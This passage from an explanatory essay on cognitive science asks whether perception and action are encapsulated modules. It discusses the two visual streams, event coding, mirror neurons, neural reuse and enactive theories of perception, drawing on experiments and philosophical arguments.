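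Grünbaum doubts that behaviour can show even that there are two representations. Judging and grasping could start from the same representation and differ in how the brain turns it into a response. For example, the hand might aim for the disc's edges, and the brain might represent their positions accurately while getting the disc's size wrong.

Henke replies that this requires a new explanation for every illusion. The edges of a disc can't explain why people flick accurately at a hollow face, where the illusion concerns distance. They also can't explain the Roelofs effect, in which an off-centre frame makes a target seem to shift sideways but has much less influence on where people point. Two representations would explain all these cases at once. This reply is good to the extent that the cases survive matched measures. Grünbaum's side now has little to explain in the most famous case, the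 Ebbinghaus illusion.

### Does the hand need conscious vision?

DF's grasping suggests that some control of movement doesn't need conscious vision. So does blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Whitwell and colleagues describe a young woman with such damage on one side who could match her grip to the width of objects she didn't perceive. Healthy people can also correct a reach when the target moves without their noticing.

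Some philosophers see this as a "zombie challenge", a term used in *Conscious Control over Action* for evidence that seems to threaten conscious control of what we do. The threat is limited because, on Goodale and Milner's account, the ventral stream handles the choice of what to do. A person has to notice a mug and decide to drink from it before her dorsal stream can guide her hand to it.

The claim that only the ventral stream produces experience is harder to establish. DF still sees depth when she uses both eyes, and Milner suggests that signals from her dorsal stream might contribute to this. If they do, the dorsal stream can affect conscious vision, even if it can't produce it alone.

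### Traffic between the streams

Milner says that defenders of the hypothesis have always regarded fully encapsulated streams as "untenable". He takes DF's failures to show what the dorsal stream normally gets from the ventral one. When posting a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time and was otherwise usually wrong by about 90 degrees. She seems to have lined up one bar of the T without being able to tell which bar it was. She also failed to adjust her hand to a disc with three finger holes, and was much worse at grasping a tilted plaque with one eye closed, which makes judging its tilt depend more on perspective.

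Experiments on healthy people support this account. Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt brain activity briefly. Pulses over a dorsal area for grasping impaired both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses over a ventral area for shape impaired only delayed ones, as expected if people rely on a stored percept once the object has gone.

Information also travels from vision for action to perception. DF was better than chance at saying whether a block was square or oblong while she was grasping it, and control experiments showed that she wasn't relying on the feeling of her hand. In monkeys, temporarily switching off a dorsal area reduced the ventral stream's response to curved surfaces and made the animals worse at telling them apart.

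These interactions between the ventral and dorsal streams are a problem for the claim that perception and action exchange only finished results. Delayed grasping could fit that claim, since the ventral stream may have finished its work before the hand moves. The monkey experiment fits it less well, because the ventral stream seems to use dorsal results while it is still working out the shape. Like the effect of sound on vision, these interactions count against strict encapsulation between small systems. They don't require beliefs to influence either stream, so they leave open whether thought can affect these systems.

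### Knowing what a tool is for

Mahon and Wu, in *Cognitive Penetration of the Dorsal Visual Stream?*, argue that the dorsal stream probably isn't closed to thought. Suppose that someone at a party reaches for a beer mug. She could lift it in many ways, but only some of them are good for drinking. Her knowledge of what mugs are for could help in three places:

- Before the dorsal stream begins, by drawing attention to the handle.
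- After it has finished, by selecting one of several grips it has prepared.
- While it is working out the grip, by serving as information it computes with.

Mahon and Wu think cognitive penetration fits the evidence better than attention to the handle or a late choice among grips, neither of which would count as penetration. Attention to the handle would determine where the hand goes, but not how it grips. Choosing a grip only at the end would mean preparing far too many.

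They also cite DF, who picks up a hammer smoothly but is as likely to take it by the head as by the handle. Healthy people can make the same mistake. Creem and Proffitt found that people doing a word-memory task often picked up tools in ways unsuited to using them. A spatial task had no such effect, so doing a second task wasn't enough to cause the mistake.

These cases show that knowledge affects how people grasp tools, but not where it has its effect. DF and the distracted participants would make the same mistakes under any of the three possibilities. The dorsal stream could also rule out most grips as awkward or tiring without using any knowledge about mugs, which weakens the argument that there are too many grips. And the drinker may simply intend to take the mug by the handle in a particular way, and on Mylopoulos's view the motor system would receive this intention as an instruction,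 without using the knowledge behind it. Mahon and Wu claim only a prima facie case and call for experiments.

Evidence that knowledge changes the size of a grip would be more telling than evidence that it changes only where people grip. Milner cites a finding that people open their hands differently for familiar brands of matchbox, according to the known size of the box. He suggests that this may be a habit from picking up such boxes before, in which case the dorsal stream could be using its own stored information. One useful test would be to tell people the size of a box they have never handled and see whether their grip changes without practice.

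The brain may also have more than one pathway for action. *ERP-based evidence for the independent processing of structural and functional action semantics* (2025) uses a model by Buxbaum in which one dorsal pathway handles grasping by shape and another, in the left hemisphere, handles use. Some patients can pick up a hammer normally but can't show how to swing it, which fits this division. If the model is right, knowledge of what a hammer is for could guide the hand without entering the computations that fit the grip to the hammer's width.

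### Modules that run from eye to hand

A system that uses light from a mug to control a grip divides the mind by task. Goodale and Humphrey call such systems visuomotor modules and give frogs as their clearest example. In the 1970s David Ingle rerouted nerves from a frog's eye to the wrong side of a midbrain structure called the tectum. The frog then snapped at the mirror image of its prey's position and jumped towards threats instead of away from them. But it still went round barriers normally, because that depends on another structure, whose nerves Ingle had left alone. So the frog can't be using one picture of the world for everything it does. Later work suggests that frogs have at least five visuomotor modules.

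Goodale and Humphrey think that the human dorsal stream contains similar modules for tasks such as moving the eyes, reaching and grasping. The frogs show that such systems can be separate, but not that they are encapsulated. The ventral stream is closer to Fodor's picture, since it supplies memory, planning and speech and isn't tied to particular movements. The hypothesis therefore combines both ways of dividing the mind. It allows many modules, but it doesn't fit a mind with one module for all of perception and another for all of action.

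How badly a separate vision for action fits Fodor's account depends on the version of the claim. On the strong version, the brain works out a mug's width twice, so even the perception of size divides by task. On the weak version, it does so once, and a single perceptual stage could serve both thought and the hand, with the division by task beginning only afterwards. But even the weak version is incompatible with a strict classical sandwich, in which visual information must pass through thought before it can guide the hand. DF's hand uses the width of a block even though that information never reaches her thinking.

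## Do perceiving and acting share representations and brain circuits?

Goodale and Milner divide vision into one system for seeing and another for guiding movement. By contrast, the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposed around 1990 that perceiving events and planning actions use the same representations. On his common coding hypothesis, people can act on what they see without first translating it into a separate motor code.

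If Prinz is right, perception and the motor system may not be encapsulated from each other, even if neither can draw on the person's beliefs. Encapsulation fails if one system uses the other's stored information or unfinished results while it works. Sharing a brain area does not by itself violate encapsulation, and neither does combining the two systems' results only afterwards, when the person decides what to do.

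### Actions as anticipated perceptions

The most developed form of common coding is the Theory of Event Coding, which Bernhard Hommel, Jochen Müsseler, Gisa Aschersleben and Prinz published in 2001. It builds on a nineteenth-century idea, which William James shared, that people produce a movement by anticipating what they will perceive when they make it. Someone turning on a lamp represents the action by the feel of the switch and the light coming on. This representation consists of feature codes, such as LEFT or BRIGHT, that also represent things she only sees. LEFT can be part of both her plan to press a switch on the left and her perception of a cup on the left.

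To plan or perceive something, the mind binds the relevant codes into what the theory calls an event file. While the code LEFT belongs to one file, it is less available for another. Planning an action should therefore sometimes make it harder to perceive something that resembles the action.

Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated six experiments associated with the theory, with 120 people in four German laboratories. In one, people pressed one of four keys according to the colour of a circle, and each press lit up a square on the screen. They were 15 milliseconds faster on average when the square's position matched the key's. The square lit up only after the press, so it could affect their speed only if they anticipated it. In another experiment, one key produced a low tone and another a high tone. After 200 presses,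 people heard one of the tones and then chose freely between the keys. They chose the key that had produced that tone 57.5 per cent of the time, or 54.7 per cent excluding those who almost always did.

These results suggest that people choose actions partly by their perceivable effects. But in Fodor's scheme, central systems choose what to do, and they are supposed to draw on perception. The theory's shared codes also represent only things in the world, including one's own body, and not the activity of the retina or the muscles. A defender of separate modules could therefore place the shared codes between the modules, in central cognition. *Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0*, a later update, rules out this reply by describing perception and action as identical processes operating on the same codes. That is a much stronger claim than these two experiments support.

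### A prepared key press and a hidden arrow

If action influenced perception, that would be a bigger problem for encapsulation. Müsseler and Hommel's *Blindness to Response-Compatible Stimuli* (1997) reported five experiments in which people were worse at identifying an arrow when it pointed the same way as a key press they had prepared. Their companion paper, *Detecting and identifying response-compatible stimuli*, also from 1997, repeats the finding and tests some simpler explanations.

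In the companion paper's first experiment, 21 people saw an arrow showing which of two keys, left or right, they should prepare to press. When they were ready, they pressed both keys together and then the prepared key as fast as they could. The double press triggered a second arrow, so it appeared just as they were about to make the prepared press. It stayed visible for an average of 36 milliseconds before a patch of random dots masked it. Afterwards, they reported which way it had pointed, with no time limit and a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. They were right 70.6 per cent of the time when it pointed away from the side of the prepared key, but only 62.6 per cent of the time when it pointed towards that side.

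On some trials the mask appeared without an arrow, and people then slightly favoured the key they had just pressed. This bias would hide the effect, so the effect doesn't seem to come from people preferring to answer "right" after pressing the left key. In a second experiment, 15 people only had to say whether there had been an arrow, so the correct answer was the same for left and right arrows. They detected 64.9 per cent of the arrows that matched the press and 70.4 per cent of those that didn't. In a third experiment, people saw the first arrow but were told to ignore it and prepare nothing. The figures were then 68.3 and 69.5 per cent, not a significant difference. The prepared press therefore seems to cause the effect, rather than the sight of two similar arrows.

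Müsseler and Hommel explain the effect by supposing that pressing the left key uses the LEFT code, which then briefly becomes unresponsive. This might stop the perceivable results of an action from triggering the action again. In later versions of the explanation, the code is unavailable because the plan is still using it.

When Janczyk and colleagues repeated the original paper's first experiment, people identified 56.8 per cent of matching arrows and 62.6 per cent of the others. The gap was not much smaller than the companion paper's, but it varied so much from person to person that the standardised effect (the average gap divided by its spread) was only 0.16, compared with 0.61 in the original. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the new effect runs from −0.02 to 0.34, which just includes zero. People also pressed the wrong key on 13.2 per cent of trials when the second arrow pointed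 away from the prepared side, compared with 6.1 per cent when it pointed towards it. Either the arrow influenced the press too, or some people mixed up their two responses.

The effect does not seem to come from people forgetting the arrow while making the press. When Peter Wühr and Müsseler showed the arrow well before the cue, so that people had to remember it while they planned, the effect disappeared. The effect is also more than the cost of doing two things at once. In *Blindness to response-compatible stimuli in the psychological refractory period paradigm*, Wühr and Müsseler found that people identify arrows less well in general when a tone requiring a key press comes close in time, and they distinguish this cost from the one specific to matching arrows. Müsseler, Wühr and Prinz (2000), in *Varying the response code in the blindness to response-compatible stimuli*, report that the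 size of the effect does not depend on how much the cue has in common with the arrow.

Related findings are less consistent. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception*, a 2012 review, contrasts this blindness with reports that actions make matching things easier to perceive. The Theory of Event Coding can explain both, because a code should be more available when it is merely active and less available when a plan has bound it. But the theory is then hard to test unless researchers can tell in advance which state the code is in. An influential 2010 study reported that people are less sensitive to a faint visual pattern when their key press usually produces it. Schwarz and colleagues (2018) did not find that effect in three large experiments.

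### Percepts or concepts?

The arrow experiments count against encapsulation only if the interference happens during visual processing. Kunde and Wühr (2003), in *Actions blind to conceptually overlapping stimuli*, investigated what the press and the arrow have in common. In their first experiment, half the participants crossed their arms, so the left hand pressed the right key. The interference depended on the key's position, not on which hand pressed it. Two further experiments replaced key presses with spoken words.

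| What people did | What they had to identify | Correct if it matched | Correct if it didn't | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a left or right key | An arrow | 67% | 74% | 50% |
| Said "left", "right", "up" or "down" | A written position word | 39% | 53% | 25% |
| Said the name of a colour | Coloured asterisks | 42.7% | 50.1% | 25% |

Saying "red" has no obvious perceptual resemblance to a red patch, so Kunde and Wühr conclude that the shared codes are concepts rather than percepts. Eder and Klauer (2009) found a similar effect for meaning. Approach movements with a lever made positive stimuli harder to detect, and avoidance movements made negative stimuli harder to detect.

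An experiment by Stevanovski, Oriet and Jolicoeur supports the same conclusion. People saw the symbol "<", which points left if it is an arrow. The experimenters told some of them that it was a headlight, whose beam would shine to the right. For these people, a right key press, rather than a left one, made the symbol harder to identify.

The symbol's shape was the same in both cases, so the interference seems to arise when people classify the shape as left or right. Fodor allowed visual modules to deliver simple concepts such as "dog", so a conceptual effect could still occur within perception. But for this effect to occur there, the instruction about headlights would have to change how vision works, which would need separate evidence. It is simpler to suppose that vision has finished processing the shape before people classify it.

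Hommel and Müsseler's findings pose a difficulty for the conceptual explanation. Key presses did not interfere with written position words, and spoken position words did not interfere with arrows, although the concepts were the same. Kunde and Wühr suggest that people may not process the meaning consistently in these combinations. This is possible, but so far the suggestion serves only to explain the exception.

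Even if the interference does occur inside vision, it is an odd case of one system using another's information. The plan to press left doesn't serve as evidence about the arrow. It only makes it harder to use a code that perceiving the arrow also requires. But a shared code within vision would still be a problem for the claim that perception and the motor system each have a proprietary database, because the code would not belong to either system alone.

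### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma recorded from single cells in area F5, a part of the macaque's frontal cortex that helps control the hand and mouth. Some cells fired both when the monkey grasped something and when it watched an experimenter do so. Hickok reports in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* that these mirror neurons made up 17 per cent of the cells sampled in the most detailed early study. About half responded to only one type of action. Mirror neurons did not respond to food by itself, or when the experimenter pretended to grasp something that wasn't there.

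Rizzolatti and two colleagues wrote in 2001 that we understand an action because "the motor representation of that action is activated in our brain". If so, recognising another person's action depends on information from the observer's own motor system.

Gregory Hickok, who studies language and the brain, thinks the recordings fit a simpler explanation, in which F5 stores a repertoire of movements and an animal can learn to associate sights and sounds with them. Other cells in F5 respond to the sight of objects that the monkey could grasp, but few researchers think the monkey recognises objects by means of these cells. Hickok also cites an experiment on people by Catmur and colleagues. Normally, watching someone move an index finger makes the observer's own index finger respond more strongly to a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex. After people had practised moving their little finger whenever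 they saw an index finger move, the sight made their little finger respond more strongly instead. They could presumably still tell which finger they were watching, so recognising the movement does not seem to depend on this response.

Patients provide more direct evidence. In a study of 22 people with damage to the left side of the brain, one could use objects perfectly but recognised only 20 per cent of mimed actions, while another scored 100 per cent for recognition but only 57 per cent for using objects. Among 37 patients in another study, the two abilities tended to decline together (a correlation of 0.58), but some patients had lost one and kept the other.

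The Parma group argues that the mirror system is too widespread to test in this way, because damage to all of it would cause general cognitive problems. Hickok replies that if the motor system is the basis of understanding, damage that impairs movement should impair understanding to a similar degree. He seems right about the strong interpretation. But the patients show only that people can recognise actions they cannot perform. Perception might still use motor information when it is available.

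Part of the difficulty is that "action understanding" has meant several things. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, lists perceiving the movement, identifying its goal and working out the person's intention. *Learning to understand others' actions* defends a middle position, that mirror neurons may develop through learned association and then contribute to understanding. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Cecilia Heyes and Catmur conclude from a decade of later work that the relevant brain areas help people tell one type of grip from another, for example, but not infer intentions. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, also describes a more cautious reappraisal.

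This modest conclusion is a bigger problem for encapsulation than a role in inferring intentions would be. Inferring why someone is reaching for a cup is a task for thought, which can use any information. Telling two grips apart is much more plausibly a perceptual task, so if disrupting a motor area impairs it, perception may be using motor information during processing. But the evidence is about whole areas, and F5 also contains cells that respond to sight or touch when the monkey isn't acting, so disrupting such an area could remove visual information instead of motor information.

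### Hearing speech with the motor system

Alvin Liberman and colleagues developed the motor theory of speech perception in the 1960s, before mirror neurons were discovered. It addresses the problem that a consonant has no constant sound. The "d" in "dee" differs acoustically from the "d" in "doo", although the tongue does much the same thing in both. Liberman proposed that listeners identify the consonant by working out how the speaker produced it, using the same system they use to speak. He and Mattingly applied this idea to grammar as well in the single language module they defended against Fodor.

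People who cannot speak clearly are a problem for the motor theory of speech perception. In a 2014 interview with the World Science Festival, Hickok points out that people with cerebral palsy can have severe difficulty producing speech yet understand words as well as anyone. According to a review quoted in his 2009 paper, the theory has few proponents among speech perception researchers.

Heyes and Catmur find "compelling evidence" that the motor system helps people distinguish speech sounds in noise, though they think it is unclear whether mirror neurons are responsible. If listeners use their knowledge of how to pronounce a syllable to work out what they are hearing, then a purely auditory speech system is not encapsulated from the motor system. A defender of modularity could appeal to Mattingly and Liberman's single module, but would then have to give up the separation between perception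 and action. Alternatively, people may silently repeat an unclear syllable while deciding what it was, in which case the motor system contributes only after auditory processing is complete. Experiments would have to rule this out before the result could count decisively against encapsulation.

Extending the idea from speech sounds to the meanings of sentences has been less successful. Earlier studies reported that people judge "Art gave you the pen" faster if they respond by moving a hand towards themselves, the direction the pen travels. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* reports that none of 18 laboratories reliably found this effect.

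### Movement signals in the visual cortex

Recordings from mice show that brain areas that process vision also carry signals related to movement. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019), Musall and colleagues recorded activity across the cortex while mice made simple decisions. Movements that the task did not require, such as fidgeting, accounted for more of the variation in activity than the task itself. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex and predicted part of their activity from the movements of the mouse's face and body.

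The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups, extended such recordings to most of the brain in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). The researchers recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice while the mice turned a wheel to move a pattern on a screen, and found activity related to the upcoming movement almost everywhere.

Finding a movement signal in the visual cortex does not show that the animal uses it to see. Stringer and colleagues found that pictures and movements affected largely independent patterns of activity across the same neurons, so another brain area could use the information about the picture without being affected by the movement. The visual system may still use some movement signals, for instance as efference copies. To find out, researchers would need to change the movement signal without changing the image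 on the retina or the animal's alertness, and then test what the animal can see.

The effect may also be much weaker in primates. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* (2023), Talluri and colleagues recorded neural activity in macaques while filming their faces and bodies. Activity in visual areas varied with movement, but mostly because the monkeys' movements changed the image on the retina.

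Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, distinguish two ways perception can depend on movement. It can depend on how a movement changes what reaches the senses, or on information about the movement itself. A camera's picture depends on movement in the first way. It changes when someone turns the camera, but the camera needs no information about the person's arm. Most of what Talluri and colleagues measured in monkeys seems to be of this first kind, so it is compatible with a visual system that receives nothing from the motor system. However, they studied only the earlier visual areas and spontaneous movements, so vision might use motor information in other areas or during deliberate action.

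### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson uses the term "neural reuse" for his claim that the brain regularly puts old circuits to new uses while keeping their original functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Broca's area. Researchers once thought it was dedicated to producing speech, but it also has a role in recognising actions, putting them in order and imagining movements. A region associated with recognising faces also becomes active when people recognise cars and birds.

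If most regions work like this, Fodor's modules lack one of their nine features, a neural architecture of their own. They could still be encapsulated, because two mental systems could use the same circuit for different purposes, just as two programs can run on the same processor without access to each other's files. Brain scans may also exaggerate the overlap, because each point in a scan averages over many neurons, and different ones may be active in the two tasks.

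But a computer can keep its files apart from its processor, while a brain stores much of what it learns in the connections that do the processing. If perceiving and moving use the same connections, learning from one may also affect the other. Reuse would then be evidence of a shared store. One test would be to train people on a movement and see whether their perception changes in a way that reflects what they learned, rather than just greater attention.

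Reuse also seems hard to reconcile with patients who lose one ability and keep others. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Neural Redundancy and Its Relation to Neural Reuse* (2019), suggests that the brain contains spare copies of similar circuits. Damage to one copy could then remove one ability without affecting others that use the same kind of circuit. On this proposal, a double dissociation between performing and recognising actions would not show that each uses its own type of circuit. But separate copies could store different information, so perception and the motor system could use the same kind of circuit and still be encapsulated from each other.

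## Is movement part of perceiving?

Embodied and enactive theories treat perceiving as something a whole living body does. They hold that action, or at least the ability to act, is part of what perception is and not just one of its causes. This goes further than saying that vision uses information about movement, since a visual system can use that information without the movement being part of seeing.

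### Hurley's argument

As Ward explains in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Susan Hurley collected cases in which a person's experience or intention seems to depend on how the signals entering the nervous system relate to those leaving it. For example, when someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to one side, the image on the retina stays still but the scene seems to jump. The usual explanation is that the visual system uses a copy of the command to the eye muscles, called an efference copy, to predict that the image will shift, and when it doesn't, the world seems to have moved with the eye.

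Hurley looked for matching cases in action. One was that of Ian Waterman, who had lost the bodily sense of where his limbs were. On her reading, his movements became intentional actions again once sight had taken over that sense's role.

These cases count against a one-way flow from perception to action. To show that action is also part of perception, Hurley adapted an argument from Kant. Someone who sees a red pencil and hears a bell has both experiences within a single point of view. A further thought, "these experiences belong together", can't be what unites them, because something would then have to unite that thought with the other two. Kant's suggestion was that an experience is mine if I can think about it. Hurley found this too demanding, since many animals seem to have a unified view of their surroundings without being able to make judgements about it, so she replaced thinking with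 ordinary action:

1. A conscious perceiver has a single point of view.
2. An experience belongs to that point of view only if the perceiver can use its content in an intention, as when someone sees a cake on the table and decides to eat it.
3. Only an agent can form intentions.
4. So only an agent can perceive consciously.

Susan Hurley thought that agency depends on perception too. She argued that philosophers often ask how perceptions come to be about things but take it for granted that intentions are about things. She called this mistake the Myth of the Giving.

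The second premise is the most open to doubt. Hurley supports it with evidence from blindsight. People with this condition can often guess an unseen object's shape or colour, but only when an experimenter prompts them. They don't use this information when deciding what to do, and Hurley thinks this is why it isn't part of their conscious view of the world. But they could instead be unable to form intentions about the object because they aren't conscious of it.

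Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to undermine Fodor's view. It requires that perceivers can use what they perceive to form intentions, and Fodor's input systems exist to supply thought with results that can be used in planning. A visual system could supply these results without having access to any of the person's beliefs. The argument also requires only intentions, not bodily movement, so a person with complete paralysis could meet its requirement.

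Hurley's later shared circuits model explains how loops between sensing and moving could produce perceptions and intentions together. It has five layers:

1. The system adjusts its output until it reaches a target, like a thermostat.
2. It learns to predict the sensory effects of its output, so it no longer has to wait for feedback.
3. The learned links also work in reverse, so that seeing a movement can evoke the command for making it.
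4. The system can hold back the movement and keep track of having done so.
5. It can simulate sensory inputs that haven't occurred, and so compare possible results before acting.

Hurley holds that we can describe a creature as having perceptions and intentions once its sensorimotor loops combine flexibly enough for it to have its own reasons for acting.

### Seeing as knowledge of what movement does

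O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The readings on the control panel no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which come from the cameras and which from the robot arms by pressing buttons and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve signal itself marks it as visual.

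On their theory, seeing differs from hearing because the signals change in different ways when the person moves. Turning the eyes shifts the image and blinking blanks it out, while neither affects sounds. Moving towards a sound makes it louder but hardly changes its pitch. They call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and propose that seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on knowing them.

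The same idea applies to the properties of objects. When the eye moves off a straight line, the line's image on the curved retina changes shape. But when the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay stimulated (assuming the line is endless). This would be true even if the optic nerve scrambled the image. A brain could use this regularity to detect straightness without first building a corrected picture of the line.

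Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, takes touch as the model for all perception. He holds that seeing is a skilled activity that takes place over time, like a blind person's exploring a room by tapping around it. In his view, the skill is implicit, practical knowledge of how movement changes sensation, and this knowledge is part of perceiving.

The theory is not that the purpose of vision is to guide movement. Someone could know how a mug's appearance changes as she walks round it without being able to use that appearance to pick the mug up. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* points out, evidence that grasping and conscious vision use separate systems doesn't refute the theory.

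### Cataracts and goggles

If Noë is right, people who receive visual signals but don't know how movement changes those signals should be unable to see properly. He calls this experiential blindness and finds it in people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults. When the bandages came off, a patient known as S.B. saw a blur where his surgeon's face was, and worked out that it was a face only because a voice came from it. But years without normal vision may also have stunted the connections in his brain and made his visual sensations abnormal. Noë accepts that this objection has some force.

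Experiments with distorting goggles avoid the problem because the wearers have normal eyes and long experience of seeing. In one by Ivo Kohler, a man wearing prism spectacles reported that walls slanted, a truck bent and the road arched like a wave whenever he moved his head. Noë interprets this as a partial failure to see, caused by the loss of familiar regularities. But the man could still recognise the truck, and his report could equally describe seeing things wrongly. A visual system that only uses information about head movements to correct the image would also make mistakes when the goggles changed the effects of those movements.

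People adapt to such goggles, but researchers disagree about what changes. According to Noë, Kohler's reports suggest that if people explore actively, their vision eventually rights itself, and things on the left look as if they are on the left again. The rival view is that vision stays the same while the felt position of the body shifts to match it. In the 1890s, George Stratton spent 81.5 hours over eight days wearing a lens that turned the image upside down. When he removed it, the scene bewildered him for several hours, but he recognised the old arrangement immediately and hardly felt that things were upside down. If his vision had flipped during the experiment, the normal scene should have looked inverted. Ward thinks both kinds of change occur together.

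Richard Held argued that people adapt to distorted vision only if they produce their own movements. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes an experiment in which people marked where the corners of a square seemed to be before and after watching their hand through a prism. They learned to compensate for the prism if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it or it stayed still. In another study, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked about, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Controlling the wheelchair themselves was not enough for them to adapt.

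Other laboratories, however, found adaptation in people whose movements were passive, and even in people who didn't move at all. A simpler explanation is that people adapt when they notice a mismatch between where they see the hand and where they feel it. When they move the hand themselves, they feel its position more precisely and the mismatch is more obvious. Active movement would then help people adapt but wouldn't be necessary.

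### The kitten carousel

Held's best-known experiment, with Alan Hein in 1963, used kittens reared in the dark, which spent three hours a day in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness, and its movements pulled the other along in a gondola, so both received much the same visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, where glass covers an apparent drop. The active kittens avoided the deep side, but the passive ones showed no sign of distinguishing it from the shallow side.

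Held and Hein concluded that normal visual development requires self-produced movement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replies that the passive kittens may have seen the drop clearly but had too little experience of walking near edges to know what it meant for them.

A follow-up by Held's group makes part of this reply less convincing. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. The kittens had all walked, so a general lack of walking experience can't explain the failures. But they could still have seen depth with either eye and learned to connect only one eye with their steps. The cliff test can't exclude this because it measures sight by how the animal steps.

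Attention may also explain the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment with kittens that couldn't walk around but had toy cars to watch. Other kittens could operate their own carts by lifting their heads. Both groups later distinguished the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens therefore don't need to walk to develop this ability, though these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and may have learned how those movements changed what they saw.

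A 2017 study placed pairs of mice on large trackballs in front of screens, with one mouse's steps controlling both displays. Recordings from the visual cortex showed that normal development depended on a link between the animal's own movement and what it saw. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that the passive mouse's steps had no regular relation to the display, so besides lacking control, it had no sensorimotor rules to learn.

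### Seeing through the skin

Sensory substitution devices present information from one sense through another. Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a system in which a video camera controls a grid of vibrating points on a blind person's back. With training, many users stopped noticing the vibrations and reported objects in the space in front of them. Some could bat a ball. Users learned to perceive objects this way only if they controlled the camera.

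Hurley and Noë explain this by saying that users have to learn how their movements change the vibrations. But someone who doesn't know how the camera is moving can't tell whether a change in the vibrations comes from the camera or the object. Information about the camera's movement might therefore be enough, whoever is moving it.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate the effect of controlling a movement from the effect of the information it produces. They blindfolded 35 pairs of participants and gave each person a device that turned the distance to an object into vibration. Both devices were on the same sliding bar, so when one person moved the bar, the other person's hand moved too and felt the same vibrations. The participants then judged which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimetres across and the other 8. The active participants were right 70.8 per cent of the time and the passive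 ones 72.1 per cent, not a significant difference.

We would expect this result if movement matters only for the sensations it produces. But several participants said they had counted how long each vibration lasted, so they may not have perceived width at all. The passive participants had also spent their lives learning how movement affects touch, and under the sensorimotor theory, they could use that knowledge without moving.

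Mark Wexler's experiments on depth provide better evidence that people's motor commands influence what they see. Bermejo and colleagues report that people perceived the same ambiguous visual motion differently when they moved their own heads, when an experimenter moved them, and when they moved themselves by turning the wheels of a wheelchair. The details of the command seem to matter, not just whether there is one. If the visual system uses these details while it works out depth, it isn't encapsulated from the motor system, unless the command counts as one of its regular inputs. Either way, these results show only that the command affects perception.

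### Is movement a cause or a part?

Ned Block, Jesse Prinz, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have all objected that evidence of this kind shows only that perception depends causally on movement. Prinz (2006) disputes seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and concludes that vision and action are related as cause and effect. In *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive*, Briscoe (2008) also argues that Noë seriously misrepresents the constitutive role of bodily action in seeing.

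Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three ways in which movement could matter to learning to perceive. It could make learning easier, it could be a necessary cause of learning, or it could be part of the learning itself. Experiments that compare people who move with people who don't can help show whether movement is necessary. But they can't easily show whether it is part of perceiving or only a necessary cause, because perception would fail without it in both cases.

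Finding that people can perceive without moving would be more informative, because it would show that movement isn't part of every act of perceiving. Paralysis is therefore an important test. Hickerson (2007), in *Knowing How to Possibly Act*, finds that Noë has two replies. One is that people who seem motionless are still moving a little, and that complete paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness. Hickerson objects that many eye movements are reflexes, whereas Noë's theory is about actions. The people who see the scene jump when they try to move a paralysed eye also count against this reply, because they can evidently still see, at least for a while.

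Noë's other reply is that paralysed people still understand how movement would change their sensations. Hickerson thinks this is the better version of the theory, and it seems to be the only one that can easily survive the objection. But it gives up the claim that movement itself, rather than just knowledge about movement, is part of every act of perceiving. Hickerson also doubts that Noë has shown that sensitivity to how movement changes sensation amounts to practical knowledge.

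The revised claim threatens modularity much less. A visual system could store the rules about how images change with eye and head movements in a proprietary database and still have no access to the person's beliefs. It might need copies of motor commands to apply the rules, but it wouldn't need access to the motor system's stored information.

Some enactivists reply to the paralysis objection by broadening what counts as activity. Bermejo and colleagues include shifts of attention, and mention that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, can learn to operate a computer with brain signals. They also point out that "passive" participants differ a great deal. In their own experiment, one person whose arm the experimenters moved was practically asleep, while another followed every movement closely. This is a good reason to interpret Held's results carefully. But if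 attending counts as acting, hardly any conscious perceiver could be passive, and the theory would no longer be mainly about the body.

In *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, Barandiaran (2012) argues that the boundary Prinz defends between perception and action reflects preconceptions built into old experimental designs. This criticism has some merit where an experiment assumes that people are either active or passive. But if a better design showed that perception depends on movement, enactivists would still have to explain why that dependence was more than causal.

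### Modules that run from sensing to moving

Rejecting the division into perceiving, thinking and acting doesn't require giving up modules. Brooks's robots, for example, still consist of separate layers. LibreTexts describes a simple case in which the lowest layer drives the robot forward and the next one steers, which together make the robot wander. The lowest layer can work without the steering layer, but the steering layer depends on it, since turning the wheels wouldn't take the robot anywhere without forward motion.

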